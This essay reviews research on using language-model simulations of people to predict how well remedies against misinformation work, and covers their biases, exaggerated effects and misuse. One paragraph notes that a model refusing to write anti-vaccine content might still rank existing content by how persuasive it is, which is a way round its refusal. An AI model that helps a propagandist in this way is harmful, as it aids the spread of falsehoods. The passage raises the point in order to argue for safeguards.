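Field trials measure what people actually share. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested adverts that reminded people to think about accuracy, in a trial with 33 million Facebook users. Among those who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the adverts reduced the chance of sharing more in the next hour by 2.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% from surveys, but a simulation that predicts survey answers doesn't necessarily predict behaviour on a platform.

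The evidence on inoculation, or warning people in advance, is also fairly encouraging. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques such as emotional language. Viewers were about five percentage points better at recognising the techniques afterwards. However, people who can recognise a technique in a test question may still share a false story.

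Researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to judge news false, whether or not it was true, but no better at telling true from false. A later meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues (2025) covered 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found better discernment without a general increase in suspicion.

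### The case for simulated experiments

The best evidence that models can predict such effects comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. GPT-4 simulated how different Americans would answer after seeing each version of the materials, and the difference in simulated answers between versions was the predicted effect. The predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did.

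*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a later version published in *Nature* in 2026, reports that correlations were still high for studies that became public only after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing published results. Open-weight models also did well. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote about the study. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

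These results concern average effects across many experiments, so they are compatible with poor predictions for individuals. But a high correlation across experiments doesn't guarantee that a model can choose the best of several similar messages. Take three invented experiments, each comparing two messages:

| Experiment | Real effects of the two messages | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 |
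| B | 10 and 11 | 11 and 10 |
| C | 20 and 21 | 21 and 20 |

The correlation between real and predicted effects is 0.99, yet the model picks the weaker message every time. The *Nature* version tested something closer to this choice, using 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many interventions. The correlations were lower than in the main set but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Since experts also find this difficult, a model could still help researchers decide what to test first.

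Models have also had some success outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments, with weaker results on complicated social issues such as ethnicity and social norms. The experiments came from published economics research, which the models may have seen in training.

Anthis and colleagues (2025) defend simulation more generally in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They accept that simulated answers lack variety, contain biases, are too agreeable, may be produced in ways unlike human thinking, and may be inaccurate in new situations. They argue that researchers can make progress on all these problems, for example with richer prompts and training on social science data, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.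 In a Stanford University article (2025), Anthis suggested that another year of work could improve simulations substantially.

More than a year later, the evidence for rapid progress is mixed. Fine-tuning on earlier experiments has helped in some studies, but newer models did not significantly improve the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested, and Pohl and colleagues found the same kinds of error in models released in 2025 and 2026. Anthis and colleagues' argument for using simulations in pilot studies is stronger than the hope of rapid progress, because researchers will still test any intervention they choose from a pilot.

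### When exaggerated effects change the decision

A simulation that exaggerates every effect equally still ranks the remedies correctly, but one that exaggerates some effects more than others may not. In this invented example, the numbers show by how many percentage points each remedy lowers the share of people willing to pass on a false story.

| Remedy | Real effect | Simulation that doubles every effect | Simulation with uneven errors |
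|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from a friend | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Fact-check label | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Accuracy nudge | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The doubling simulation ranks the remedies correctly, and anyone who knows about the doubling can correct its estimates by dividing by two. The uneven simulation reverses the order, so a platform that relied on it would choose the accuracy nudge over corrections from friends. The nudge would stop 10,000 people in every million from sharing the story, while corrections would have stopped 40,000.

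The uneven case is realistic, since the digital twins reacted too strongly to accuracy nudges but too weakly to the details of imagined situations.

Even uniform exaggeration, if uncorrected, can mislead researchers who use a simulation as a pilot study to decide how many participants they need. Suppose a remedy really lowers sharing from 40% to 36%. A trial needs about 2,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the simulation predicts a fall to 32%, the researchers will calculate that 560 people per group are enough. A trial that small has less than a 30% chance of detecting the real effect, so they may abandon a remedy that works.

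### Overlooked remedies and unfairly labelled groups

Tests on simulated people are especially likely to miss remedies that work through friends and family. In *Political Fact-Checking on Twitter*, Margolin, Hannak and Weber (2018) studied real exchanges in which one user corrected another. People were more likely to accept a correction from a mutual follower than from a stranger. The simulated people in Choi and colleagues' study barely responded to information about their friends, so a similar simulation might show no difference between the two. A health agency might then pay for more labels and never try training people to talk to their relatives.

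Simulations can also suggest that certain kinds of people are to blame for misinformation. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten news articles along chains of GPT-4o characters, each of which rewrote the text. After every rewrite, another model checked how many of ten facts it could still recover from the text. Articles lost more facts in chains made up entirely of young parents than in chains of any of the other 20 personas. Religious leaders and a rural teacher were also among the ten worst.

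Maurya and colleagues hope their results will help identify the people and topics that future efforts against misinformation should target. But no real young parents rewrote anything, and few people rewrite a news story before they share it. The scoring also counts a missing fact as misinformation. The researchers labeled a chain "propaganda" if it lost more than three of the ten facts on average, even if everything left in the text was true. A young parent who shortened a story to the part about children would score badly without having said anything false. The researchers do recommend checking such simulations against human data.

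Models often exaggerate the differences between groups, so a campaign based on their output could insult one group and neglect another. If 33% of one group and 27% of an equally large second group believe a rumour, the second group contains 45% of the believers. If a simulation puts the figures at 55% and 5%, that share appears to be only 8%, and a campaign aimed only at the first group would miss nearly half of the people it was meant to reach.

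A researcher's instructions can create the same problem. In their network study, Li and colleagues told GPT-3.5 in the prompt that highly agreeable people are gullible. If agreeable characters had spread more false stories, this would have shown only that the model followed its instructions.

### Simulated audiences for false messages

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood could also test different versions on simulated people. In their *Nature* article, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such content might still agree to rank existing examples by their likely effect, and therefore argues for safeguards against such ranking as well as against requests to write harmful messages.

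The weaknesses that make simulations unreliable for testing remedies also make them unreliable for testing propaganda. A propagandist who trusts a simulated audience may choose the wrong message or target the wrong group. This protects the public only partly, because someone sending out many cheap messages can succeed even if most of them fail, whereas a health agency that makes the same mistake may use up its budget and lose public trust. Better simulations would help both, so researchers who improve them should consider who will be able to use them.

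### Which uses are defensible?

How much human evidence a simulation needs depends on what happens if it is wrong.

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Finding unclear questions and thinking of new remedies | None in advance, since a person can judge each suggestion |
| Choosing which messages to test on people first | Earlier experiments in which the model ranked similar messages roughly as people's reactions did |
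| Making a trial with people more precise | Real participants in both the treatment and control groups |
| Deciding whether to pay for a remedy | A trial of that remedy with people, preferably one that measures behaviour |
| Predicting how a remedy affects the spread of a rumour | Human data on starting beliefs, on reactions to the remedy and on how friends influence each other |
| Identifying gullible groups | Large human samples from those groups, which make the simulation unnecessary |

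The studies by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues do not meet the standard for predicting spread, but they can suggest ideas to test. The personalised verdicts, for example, could be tested in a trial with readers. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when adding model predictions to a randomised experiment makes it more precise, and provides software for dividing a budget between participants and predictions.

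Choosing which messages to test is probably the most useful of these applications at present, but researchers who test only the messages that the simulation ranked highest will never find out which good ones it rejected. An agency with 20 draft corrections and enough money to test six could test the top four and two chosen at random from the other 16. Two messages are too few to judge the simulation by, but if the random choices do as well as the top-ranked ones over several campaigns, the agency can stop paying for the simulation.
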